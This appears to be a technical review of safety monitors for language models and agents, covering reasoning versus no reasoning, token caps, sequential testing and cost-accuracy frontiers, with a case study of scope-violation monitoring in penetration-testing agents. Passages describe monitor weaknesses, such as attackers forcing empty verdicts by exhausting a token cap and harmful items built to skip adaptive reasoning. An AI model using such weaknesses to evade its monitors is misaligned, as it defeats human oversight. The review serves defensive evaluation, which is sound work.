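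A cheaper remedy is to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it is, say, 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% in reasoning mode, though the model still did better overall without reasoning. Averaging over several samples of reasoning, as Pramod and colleagues did for their monitors, should restore some intermediate scores, since each sample may argue for a different verdict, but it requires more output.

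All of this assumes the operator can see the probabilities behind the label. Some providers don't reveal them, so the operator has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. For QwQ-32B under this kind of prompt, reasoning raised recall at 1% from 10.0% to 15.5% when the score was the stated confidence, but lowered it from 30.6% to 16.8% when the score was the label's probability. A model tends to state the same few round numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

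### Leaving the reasoning out of training

A model with its reasoning switched off might still benefit from having learned to reason. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, removed the reasoning from training as well. Na used GuardReasoner's public training set of 127,465 examples, each with the correct verdicts and a written argument for them. Na trained one version of Llama 3.2 1B to write the argument and then the verdicts, and another to write only the verdicts. Na kept everything else the same and trained each version with three random seeds.

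The model trained with reasoning had an average F1 of 81.35 over three tasks and 13 test sets, compared with 81.42 for the one trained without it, a difference well within the variation between seeds. GuardReasoner's own 1-billion-parameter model, which had a longer training recipe, reached 82.05 in the same tests, so the full recipe added at most 0.63 points. On T5, an older and smaller type of model, reasoning lowered the score by 7 points, but Na treats that as supporting evidence only, because such models can have other problems writing long outputs.

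Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the verdicts alone. It reached 82.90, slightly ahead of GuardReasoner's 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. This shows that a small model can be good enough. But the comparison is less controlled because the encoder has a different design and more recent pretraining, so it doesn't show that reasoning made the larger models worse.

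Na estimates that the encoder uses about a hundredth of the reasoning monitor's computation. That estimate assumes the monitor reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. In practice, a server stores its results for earlier tokens, so each new token takes far less computation. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the encoder needs about 0.4 trillion operations for a 500-token item. The 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, writing 279 tokens, needs 1.6 to 2 trillion, four or five times as many. The hundredfold figure is closer to the difference in delay, because the encoder needs only one pass.

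The encoder also takes fewer resources to train. It scored 81.43 with a quarter of the data. When the rules change, its developer needs new labels but not new written arguments, which a reasoning monitor needs for every training example.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the encoder's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning monitor's was 10.1%. The two differ in more than reasoning, but the gap is similar to the one Chegini and colleagues measured on a single model.

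### Does the reasoning change the verdict at all?

Na argues, based on two results, that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. Sampling the reasoning several times for each item and taking a majority vote changed the final verdict on only 5.08% of items. A probe on the model's activations had about 0.67 confidence that an item was harmful both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

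The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because samples would also agree if the model reasoned properly about each item and kept reaching the same answer. Determining whether the reasoning changed the verdict requires comparing it with the verdict the same model gives without reasoning. The probe is more direct evidence, but its average could stay flat because rises on some items cancel out falls on others.

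Chegini and colleagues directly compared verdicts made with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning changed many of them. Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning wrongly called 1,095 safe items unsafe when it answered directly. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of those errors and wrongly flagged 63 other safe items. Yet its overall accuracy on safety fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, which suggests that it also missed many unsafe items it had caught before. Reasoning seems to have made this model more likely to call items safe, but no better at telling safe items from unsafe ones.

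The two studies probably reached different results because they used different models. Na's reasoning monitor was trained on arguments that always supported the correct label, so it had little training in revising an initial judgment. A general-purpose model prompted to reason before answering has not been trained this way. Na's conclusion is therefore best limited to small monitors fine-tuned on finished arguments, as Na also says.

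A similar result may hold for images, since reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model missed when processing the image. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which tests monitors for images and text, suggests that the model's image-processing component limits accuracy whether or not the monitor reasons.

### More effort from the same monitor

Some reasoning monitors let the operator choose how much they reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has three settings. In *ADAGUARD*, a paper from the bank Capital One, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the 20-billion-parameter version at each setting. They used five public test sets and one of their own, in which each item comes with a list of custom policies. They also ran two other monitors with and without reasoning: DynaGuard, which takes written policies like gpt-oss-safeguard does, and their own AdaGuard, built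 on a small Gemma 4 model.

| Monitor and setting | Output tokens | Seconds per item | Average F1, six sets | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 199 | 8.1 | 90.5 | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 570 | 22.1 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 1,600 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 58 | 2.3 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning | 151 | 6.7 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
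| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 116 | 2.6 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning | 1,069 | 11.6 | 89.7 | 88.2 |

Raising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort from low to medium nearly tripled its output but did not improve its score. High effort used eight times as many tokens as low effort and scored 8.5 points lower. The score dropped on all six datasets, from 4 points on HarmBench to 11 on Aegis 2.0.

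A drop that large may mean that some answers were cut off or unreadable. If the test limited output length, a monitor that averages 1,600 tokens of reasoning would sometimes have reached the limit before giving a verdict. Leong saw reasoning models return nothing for this reason. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report a length limit for gpt-oss-safeguard or the share of its answers that were cut off or unreadable, so the cause is unknown. If they scored unreadable answers as wrong, such failures on roughly 9% of items would be enough to produce the whole drop.

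The pattern fits such failures fairly well. F1 barely changed between low and medium effort and then dropped sharply, as it would if only the longest answers hit a limit. On HarmBench, the monitor had a perfect score at both lower settings and 96.0 at the highest, so it failed on items that it had judged correctly with 199 tokens. But the scores would look the same if longer reasoning led the monitor to abandon correct initial judgments. Counting the unreadable answers and rescoring only the items with readable answers at all three settings would distinguish the two explanations.

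*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 monitors, leaves answers without a verdict out of its scores, which would hide a failure of this kind. Pramod and colleagues give such answers the safest score, which would count the failure as missed harm. The cause makes little difference to an operator who runs the monitor under the same limits, because a monitor that returns no verdict protects nobody. But the cause does matter for judging whether long reasoning harms judgement, and the 82.0 can't be used as evidence that it does. The comparison of low and medium effort is more reliable evidence on that question.

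*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents a reasoning monitor, treats long reasoning as essential for complex tasks but reports that models often keep writing after they have found the answer. The monitor's training therefore penalises length only when the verdict is correct.

### Where reasoning does help

Reasoning had mixed results on the custom policies in the table, which test the common argument that it helps with policies a monitor never saw in training. It raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points and lowered DynaGuard's by 0.2. AdaGuard without reasoning scored 86.6, almost the same as gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort, while Llama Guard 3, which has built-in categories, scored 73.7. Much of the benefit seems to come from reading the policy, with or without reasoning. AdaGuard had an advantage on this set because the researchers generated its training policies by the same method as the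 test policies, though from different categories of harm.

Reasoning helps most clearly on hard items. Kazemi Rad and colleagues had three models judge each pair of item and policy 32 times, and called the pair hard if any model's judgments agreed less than 85% of the time. On easy pairs, reasoning made little difference. On hard pairs, it raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points, even before any training for the task. For a trained 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, it raised F1 from 21.8 to 44.9, which is still poor.

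These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of reasoning. A larger model produced the correct answers by writing out its own reasoning, and a second model checked the result. A monitor that reasons in a similar way may agree with those answers more often just because of that similarity, especially on pairs where models disagree. One human reviewer agreed with the checking model about whether to accept the final verdict in 93% of cases, but the sample was only 82 pieces of reasoning.

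Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. During AdaGuard's training, the researchers compared each verdict the model gave after reasoning with one it gave without reasoning. By the end, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a right one wrong in about 17%. It changed about two in five verdicts for a net gain of about 6 percentage points.

The benefit of longer reasoning depends on how many items are hard. About 31% of the pairs in the custom-policy set were hard, so an 8-point gain on those adds roughly 2.5 points overall. If only 1% of live traffic were hard, the same gain would add less than a tenth of a point, and the operator would still pay for reasoning on every item. AdaGuard has a mode that reasons only about the policies it predicts will be difficult.

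Reasoning helped most in tasks that need several steps. In the document-checking tests by Chegini and colleagues, it raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5% on questions about financial documents, and from 54.7% to 80.4% on questions that require counting or arithmetic. But recall was still low when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall on the financial questions was 15.8% with reasoning and 10.2% without. At a false-positive rate of 15%, it was 92.0% with reasoning and 29.6% without.

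Na expects the same division in safety work. On the standard test sets, a single weighted sum of the encoder's internal numbers separates harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926, which leaves little for step-by-step reasoning to add. Reasoning should help more when a policy has several interacting conditions or a decision depends on looking something up. Current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit. The moderation set built by Waibl and colleagues excludes borderline content, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful user requests in it while flagging none of the harmless ones.

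Disguised requests are harder to classify. When Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless questions in the language of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models used as monitors. The detectors seem to react to jailbreak language regardless of the request inside it. But the general-purpose models are also larger and have broader knowledge, so we can't tell from this result how much of their advantage comes from reasoning.

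Reasoning may help a monitor most when it judges an agent's actions, but none of these studies tested that. Deleting a folder, for example, is routine if the user asked for a clean-up but serious if the agent was only supposed to read the files. The monitor has to connect the action with an instruction that may be hundreds of messages back, which seems closer to checking an answer against a document than to labelling a rude message. A reasoning stage cut false alarms in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which offers some practical support for this idea.

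An operator may also want a monitor's reasoning as a record, regardless of its effect on accuracy. For instance, the operator can use it to explain a verdict to a user who appeals. However, if Na is right about small monitors, the written reasoning may not be what caused the verdict. The monitor can also write explanations only where someone will read them. At a flag rate of 1.08%, writing 285 tokens about each flagged item adds an average of about 3 tokens per decision, compared with 285 for a monitor that explains every decision.

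## Can a monitor stop reasoning early without losing accuracy?

Most items are easy to judge, so a monitor could save money by gathering evidence only until it has enough for a verdict. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gave a rule for when to stop gathering evidence, the sequential probability ratio test. Factories used it in quality control, where every extra inspection costs money.

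### Wald's test

The test weighs two hypotheses, here that an item is unsafe and that it is safe. Each new observation, such as a monitor's verdict, adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total:

L = sum of ln( P(verdict | unsafe) / P(verdict | safe) )

A verdict that is more likely on unsafe items raises the total, and one that is more likely on safe items lowers it. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of α and a miss rate of β, the test stops at one of two boundaries:

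flag the item when L ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)

clear the item when L ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))

Between the boundaries, it asks for another verdict.

Suppose the operator wants a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The boundaries are then ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.50 and ln(0.1/0.99) = −2.29. If a single verdict has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a flag adds ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 and a pass adds ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50. Two passes bring the total to −3.01 and clear the item. Two flags bring it to only 4.16, so a third is needed to condemn the item. After one flag and one pass, the total is 0.58 and the test continues.

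If the verdicts are independent, these figures determine the probability of every possible sequence. The smallest fixed number of verdicts that meets both targets is five, decided by majority vote.

| | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Verdicts per safe item | Verdicts per unsafe item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5 | 5 |
| Wald's test | 0.4% | 5.4% | 2.5 | 3.8 |

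Wald's test makes fewer errors than the majority vote and costs half as much on safe items, which make up nearly all of the traffic. Its error rates are below the targets because the total usually overshoots the boundary. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A single item can still need many verdicts. In the example, 4% of safe items and 13% of unsafe ones are undecided after five.

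In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) extend the test to several language models with different prices, delays and error rates. They rate each model by its price per verdict divided by the average evidence a verdict adds. In the example, a verdict on a safe item moves the total towards "safe" by an average of 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = 1.15. Where harm is rare, the best choice is therefore the model that clears safe items most cheaply, even if it is mediocre at confirming harm. They also prove that when each verdict adds little evidence, the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential plan.

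Li and colleagues' rule stops once the probability of a wrong decision on the item falls below a target. Because that probability depends on the base rate, the rule can stop too early when harm is rare. If 0.1% of items are harmful, an item is 99.9% likely to be safe before any monitor has read it, so the rule would meet a 1% target without any verdicts. Li and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. Wald's boundaries avoid the problem because they limit misses and false alarms separately.

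### Why asking the same model again adds little

All these savings depend on the verdicts being independent. Given that an item is unsafe, each verdict must have the same 80% chance of being a flag, whatever the earlier verdicts were. Repeated verdicts from one model don't meet this condition. A model that misses a request because it is disguised will probably miss it again.

In the extreme case, the model gives the same verdict on an item every time. It always flags 80% of unsafe items and 10% of safe items, and never flags the rest. Wald's test then clears every missed unsafe item after two safe verdicts and classifies every false alarm as unsafe after three flags. The false-positive rate is 10% and the miss rate is 20%, the same as with one verdict, but the operator pays for an average of 2.1 verdicts per safe item and wrongly believes that the test has met its targets of 1% false positives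 and 10% misses.

Real models seem fairly close to this extreme. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 agent runs eight times each, to decide whether the agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. If errors were independent, 91.1% unanimity would require an error rate of about 1.2% per verdict, so the judge either was almost never wrong or repeated its mistakes. A monitor that misses one unsafe item in five could agree with itself this often only by repeating its mistakes.

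Consistency also varies from item to item. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked two models to pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. On many questions the verdict never changed, while on others it changed about half the time. Each model's verdict changed in more than 20% of repeats on eight questions. Wald's formula requires a single error rate, which would not describe either the stable or the unstable questions well.

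Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k verdicts are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Repeats of one model should correlate more strongly than this. With a correlation of 0.9, five verdicts would be worth 1.09.

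Wald's test can validly be applied to repeated samples of the same item, because those samples are independent draws. *ConSol* (2025) applies it to a model's two most frequent answers and stops sampling once one is clearly ahead. The test can show with few samples which answer the model gives most often, but not whether that answer is right. A monitor whose first verdict already matches the majority 97.7% of the time also has little to gain from finding the majority faster.

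### A calibrated threshold does about as well

A sequential test doesn't have to assume that scores are independent if it estimates from labelled examples how likely a whole sequence of scores is on safe and on unsafe items. The e-valuator method does this for scores that arrive while a model is still writing. For each step, it trains a classifier on all the scores up to that step and converts the classifier's output into a likelihood ratio.

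Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared it with a much simpler rule at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their rule raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below one fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on n labelled safe examples and takes the highest threshold for which

(n × share of examples falsely flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

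where ε is the highest false-positive rate the operator will accept. With 999 safe examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold qualifies. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, and only if live traffic resembles them. A stricter version gives a guarantee that holds for most individual sets, but it usually needs more examples.

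Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on mathematical solutions and on two sets of harmful exchanges. On the mathematics, e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the fixed threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through. One version of e-valuator had the highest recall on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, while the fixed threshold had the highest recall on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges. The fixed threshold also raised its alarms earlier on both sets of exchanges.

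The score mattered more than the stopping rule. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the monitor had been trained to judge unfinished text, but stayed below 80% on the provoked conversations, where the scores came from Llama Guard. A score taken from the probabilities that the writing model gave its own words requires no extra model, but it did much worse than a separate monitor. At a false-positive rate of about 30% on the mathematics, it caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the monitor caught more than 90%. That comparison used false-positive targets from 5% to 50%, so it doesn't show how these methods would perform at 1%.

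The fixed threshold also has only one boundary. It stops harmful output early, which protects the user and saves the tokens the model would have written. A safe conversation never triggers it, so the monitor processes the whole conversation. Wald's test has a second, lower boundary that clears safe items quickly, and most of its savings come from that boundary.

An operator could check a monitor's probability of "Unsafe" after each sentence of its reasoning and stop when it is close to 0 or 1. But each sentence builds on the last, so the sentences are not independent evidence. Chegini and colleagues found that on false alarms the probability rose steadily towards 1. Stopping early would therefore save tokens but keep many of the errors of the full reasoning. Scoring without any reasoning uses even fewer tokens, and in their tests it was also better when false alarms had to be rare.

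### Learning when to reason

A monitor can instead decide before it starts whether an item needs reasoning. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that gives a quick verdict first and reasons only when needed. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say it uses a confidence threshold to decide when to reason. However, once the model has written "safe" or "unsafe", its reasoning may only justify that word. SingGuard's developers tried to reduce this effect by excluding the first word from the updates in the last stage of training and rewarding the final answer.

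Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained AdaGuard to choose when to reason. In its adaptive mode, it labels each policy as low or high difficulty for the item being checked and writes reasoning only for the high-difficulty ones. Training began with examples of all three modes: no reasoning, full reasoning and adaptive. After this stage, the adaptive mode reasoned about only 0.4% of policies. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 32%.

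Whenever the model chooses to reason in that second stage, the training program also has it judge the same item under the same policy without reasoning. The main reward compares the two verdicts.

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, and the pair is hard | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, and the pair is easy | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
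| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A correct verdict without reasoning earns a reward of 1.0, and needless reasoning on an easy pair reduces that by 0.2. A separate reward penalises the model for skipping reasoning on a pair that the training data marks as hard. A larger model also grades the written reasoning. Good reasoning increases the reward for a correct verdict, but never enough to make unneeded reasoning score higher than skipping it.

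When the researchers removed the comparison, the monitor soon reasoned about nearly every policy. With both the comparison and the grading, it reasoned about 37% of policies at the point where they compared the variants, and its F1 of 80.0 was about the same as that of the variants that always reasoned.

The finished monitor gave these results on the six test sets described earlier:

| AdaGuard mode | Output tokens | Seconds per item | Average F1 |
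|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 116 | 2.6 | 89.3 |
| Full reasoning | 1,069 | 11.6 | 89.7 |
| Adaptive | 669 | 7.5 | 90.3 |

Adaptive reasoning used 400 fewer tokens than full reasoning and scored slightly higher. The token saving is the firmer result, because the higher score depends on one test set, SORRY-Bench, where adaptive reasoning led by 6.2 points. On the other five sets, full reasoning led by about half a point on average.

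It is less clear whether adaptive reasoning is worth using instead of no reasoning. On average, it raises F1 by one point but uses 553 more tokens and takes nearly five seconds longer. The change in F1 ranged from −1.0 points on WildGuard to +2.9 on SORRY-Bench. If we treat the six test sets as a sample of possible tests, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the average gain may be zero.

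If the gain is real, it could be well worth the money. At Haiku 5.5's output price of $0.50 per million tokens, 553 extra tokens per decision cost about $280 per million decisions. For a monitor with around 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on a balanced test set, one point of F1 corresponds to either recall about two points higher or a false-positive rate about two points lower. In a million conversations with 1,000 harmful ones, that means either 20 more catches, at $14 each, or about 20,000 fewer false alarms, at just over a cent each. Paying a person to review a false alarm costs far more than a cent. The delay may be a bigger objection than the cost if users have to wait for the verdict.

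Live traffic would probably reduce both the cost and the benefit of the adaptive mode, because it has fewer hard items than these test sets. On most conversations, the adaptive mode would then cost little more than no reasoning. The main danger is that the monitor will skip reasoning on a harmful item that looks easy, when reasoning might have exposed it. Attackers have good reason to write such items, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues did not test the switch against someone trying to fool it.

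In the same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low effort was about as accurate as the adaptive mode and used less than a third of the tokens, although it is a much larger model and took slightly longer.

### Six internal steps in place of written reasoning

Sai and colleagues' monitor, CoLaGuard, still reasons before writing its verdict, but for a fixed six steps and without writing words. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then uses that word as input when producing the next one. At each of the six steps, CoLaGuard instead mixes the numbers from its last layer with a weighted average of the words it would have been likely to write, and uses the result as its next input.

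The researchers first trained the model on GuardReasoner's data to write out its full reasoning. They then replaced the written steps one at a time with internal ones, until the model wrote only its verdict. They chose six internal steps because about 80% of the training examples had six reasoning steps or fewer.

| 8-billion-parameter monitor | Internal steps | Milliseconds per item | Average F1 |
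|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | none | 111 | 75.6 |
| CoLaGuard | 0 | 236 | 80.9 |
| CoLaGuard | 2 | 256 | 82.3 |
| CoLaGuard | 4 | 294 | 82.4 |
| CoLaGuard | 6 | 342 | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner, written reasoning | none | 4,408 | 83.8 |

CoLaGuard's F1 matched the reasoning monitor's. CoLaGuard saves time by taking six internal steps instead of writing more than 270 tokens, even though each step takes about 18 milliseconds and each token about 15. These times are roughly four to six times as long as those Liu and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner. The difference shows how much timing depends on the equipment and software, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

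How much the internal steps contribute is uncertain. Without them, CoLaGuard was still 5.4 points ahead of Llama Guard 3, so most of its advantage over that model came from something else, probably better training data. The steps added another 2.9 points, but the lower scores came from removing steps from a model trained with six. A model trained from the start to answer directly might not have needed the steps, just as Na's models did not need written reasoning.

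A fixed number of steps makes costs predictable because the monitor can't generate thousands of reasoning tokens on a single item. The slowest verdicts therefore take little longer than the average one, apart from differences in input length. But the operator loses the written reasoning, and Sai and colleagues warn that this may make biases inherited from the training data harder to detect. Their comparison uses F1, so it doesn't show whether the internal steps push scores to the extremes, as written reasoning does, and lower recall when false alarms must be rare.

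### Token caps and missing verdicts

The crudest way to limit reasoning is to cap the number of tokens a model may write. With many commercial models, the cap covers hidden reasoning as well as the answer. If the reasoning reaches the cap, the provider returns an empty reply with no error message and still charges for the tokens.

Leong's 16-token cap prevented three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from returning any valid scores when they had to rate 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts from 0 to 1. With a 500-token cap, o3 and o4-mini scored all 100 prompts and Gemini scored 99. Each model gave every harmful prompt it scored a higher rating than any harmless one.

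Leong then varied the cap for o3 at its low reasoning setting. The share of prompts that received a score followed an S-shaped curve:

share scored = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

where T is the cap, T₅₀ is the cap at which half the prompts get a score, and k sets the steepness. For harmless prompts, T₅₀ was the 46 tokens mentioned earlier and k was 0.173, so 90% received a score at 59 tokens. For the harmful prompts, with a T₅₀ of 117, it took 164 tokens to reach 90%.

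The difference can mislead anyone who tests a cap on ordinary traffic. In this table, the figures for harmless prompts come from the fitted curve, while those for harmful prompts are measurements on 10 to 30 attempts each.

| Cap in tokens | Harmless prompts scored | Harmful prompts scored |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98% | 0% |
| 80 | 99.7% | 13% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 85% |
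| 200 | over 99.9% | 100% |

At 100 tokens, nearly every harmless prompt gets a score, but more than half of the harmful ones get none. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful in this way, about 550 of them would get no verdict, and the operator might well ignore the failures because they would affect fewer than one call in a thousand. These thresholds apply to one model and one short scoring prompt, and a monitor with a long policy to consider would probably need more tokens.

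The damage depends on what the software does with an empty reply. If it records "safe", all 550 conversations get through, and an attacker can evade the monitor by writing something that takes it a long time to reason about. If it records "unsafe", the monitor may appear to flag everything. This happened in Leong's first round of tests, where the software gave every empty reply the maximum risk score.

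A missing verdict should therefore count as a failure, never as "safe". In a test, the researcher should report the share of missing verdicts separately for safe and unsafe items, because an overall figure hides the pattern in the table. In use, the software can retry with a higher cap, hold the reply, or pass the item to another monitor or a person.

A tight cap also saves less than it seems to, because it only cuts off the items that need more reasoning and doesn't make the model more concise. A reply that finishes in 60 tokens costs the same under a cap of 100 as under a cap of 500. An operator who wants shorter reasoning should use a lower effort setting or a monitor trained to write less, and set the cap high enough that only a runaway reply will reach it.

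## How can monitors with different costs and error rates be compared on one chart?

An operator choosing among models, prompts and effort settings has to compare monitors that differ in cost, recall and false alarms. The operator can often rule out some monitors before deciding how much each of these factors matters.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One monitor dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If c is the cost per decision, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, monitor A dominates monitor B when

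c_A ≤ c_B, R_A ≥ R_B and F_A ≤ F_B

and at least one of these is a strict inequality. On those measures nobody has a reason to run B, however they weigh money against missed harm. In the tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, for example, gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort dominated the same monitor at high effort, because it had a higher F1 and used fewer tokens.

The monitors that no other monitor dominates make up the Pareto frontier, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) proves that any finite set of models has exactly one. With cost and a single measure of quality, finding it takes one pass through a sorted list:

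1. Sort the monitors from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the better one first.
2. Keep the first monitor.
3. Go down the list and keep a monitor only if it scores higher than all those above it. (If two tie on both cost and score, neither dominates the other, so they stay or go together.)

When there are three or more measures, the simplest method is to compare every pair of monitors and remove each one that another dominates, because sorting alone isn't enough. Forty monitors make 780 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

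On a chart with cost along the bottom and quality up the side, the frontier is the upper left edge of the points. A logarithmic cost axis helps when prices differ a hundredfold.

### From agent rankings to monitors

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued for such charts when rankings of AI agents rarely reported cost. An agent can easily raise its accuracy by spending more, because it can keep trying until its program passes the tests supplied with the problem. They retested three elaborate coding agents on 164 programming problems, alongside some simple baselines. One baseline, which retried GPT-4 up to five times with a little more randomness each time, was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the three agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more.

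*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine models and nine benchmarks, using 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a benchmark. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) drew separate frontiers for F1, precision and recall, each against cost and against time.

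Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) applied the approach to monitors. Sixteen models rated 2,904 coding-agent sessions from 1 to 10 for the severity of a planted failure. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, at $0.42 each, and Sonnet 5 ranked them nearly as well at 40% of the cost. Apollo Research advised against using about half of the models as single monitors because a cheaper or better model dominated them.

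A dominated monitor can still be useful when combined with another. GPT-5.4 Nano is on one of Apollo Research's two lists of dominated models, but it is also in the recommended low-budget pair, with Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging two models' scores helps when the models make different mistakes, and a chart of single monitors can't show that benefit.

### A worked case: ScopeJudge

Penetration testers attack a client's computer systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The client's request sets the scope, such as which machines the testers may touch. An AI agent doing this work could break the law with one tool call outside the scope, so a monitor can check each call before it runs. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models perform this check in *ScopeJudge*.

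Caldwell and colleagues gave agents built on five models a set of tasks in which the most direct route to the goal crosses a stated boundary. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 of the runs, and the majority vote counted as correct. Violations made up 7.7% of the calls, or about 380. The testers agreed unanimously on 88.1% of calls. When each tester was scored against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78, which is a rough guide to how well any monitor could do.

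Eight models served as monitors, each with five amounts of context:

- a general policy and the proposed call
- the same plus the user's request
- the same plus the agent's earlier calls
- the same plus summaries of what those calls returned
- the whole record, including the agent's reasoning

That makes 40 configurations. The table shows 11 of them, sorted by cost at June 2026 prices. The last two columns mark the rows that remain after the sorting procedure when quality is measured by F1 and by recall, respectively.

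| Monitor | Context | Cost per 1,000 calls | Recall | Flag rate | F1 | F1 frontier | Recall frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Policy only | $0.46 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Policy only | $0.69 | 24.9% | 3.2% | 0.351 | yes | yes |
| Trinity-Large | Plus request | $0.76 | 87.2% | 24.1% | 0.422 | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Plus request | $0.77 | 80.1% | 15.9% | 0.524 | yes | |
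| GPT-5.4-mini | Plus request | $1.15 | 86.5% | 19.1% | 0.498 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plus request | $1.84 | 90.7% | 24.6% | 0.433 | | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plus request | $2.03 | 80.8% | 14.7% | 0.553 | yes | |
| GLM-5.2 | Plus earlier calls | $3.22 | 87.2% | 13.3% | 0.637 | yes | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plus request | $4.20 | 94.2% | 18.8% | 0.547 | | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Whole record | $6.01 | 86.2% | 12.6% | 0.656 | yes | |
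| Claude Opus 4.8 | Whole record | $17.64 | 84.1% | 13.9% | 0.595 | | |

GLM-5.2 has the highest F1. With the whole record, it scores 0.656 at $6.01 per 1,000 calls and dominates Opus, which scores 0.595 at $17.64. The cheaper GLM configuration, at $3.22, also has a higher F1 and a lower cost than every Opus configuration in the test.

The results are very different for recall. Opus with the policy and the request catches 94.2% of violations, the most in the table. Both GLM configurations drop off the frontier because Trinity-Large matches the recall of the better GLM configuration at less than a quarter of the price.

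But Trinity-Large gets that recall by flagging many more calls. In 1,000 calls with 77 violations, both monitors catch 67, but Trinity-Large raises about 174 false alarms, against 66 for GLM. GLM costs $2.46 more and avoids 108 false alarms. That is just over two cents per false alarm avoided, far less than it would cost to have a person review each one.

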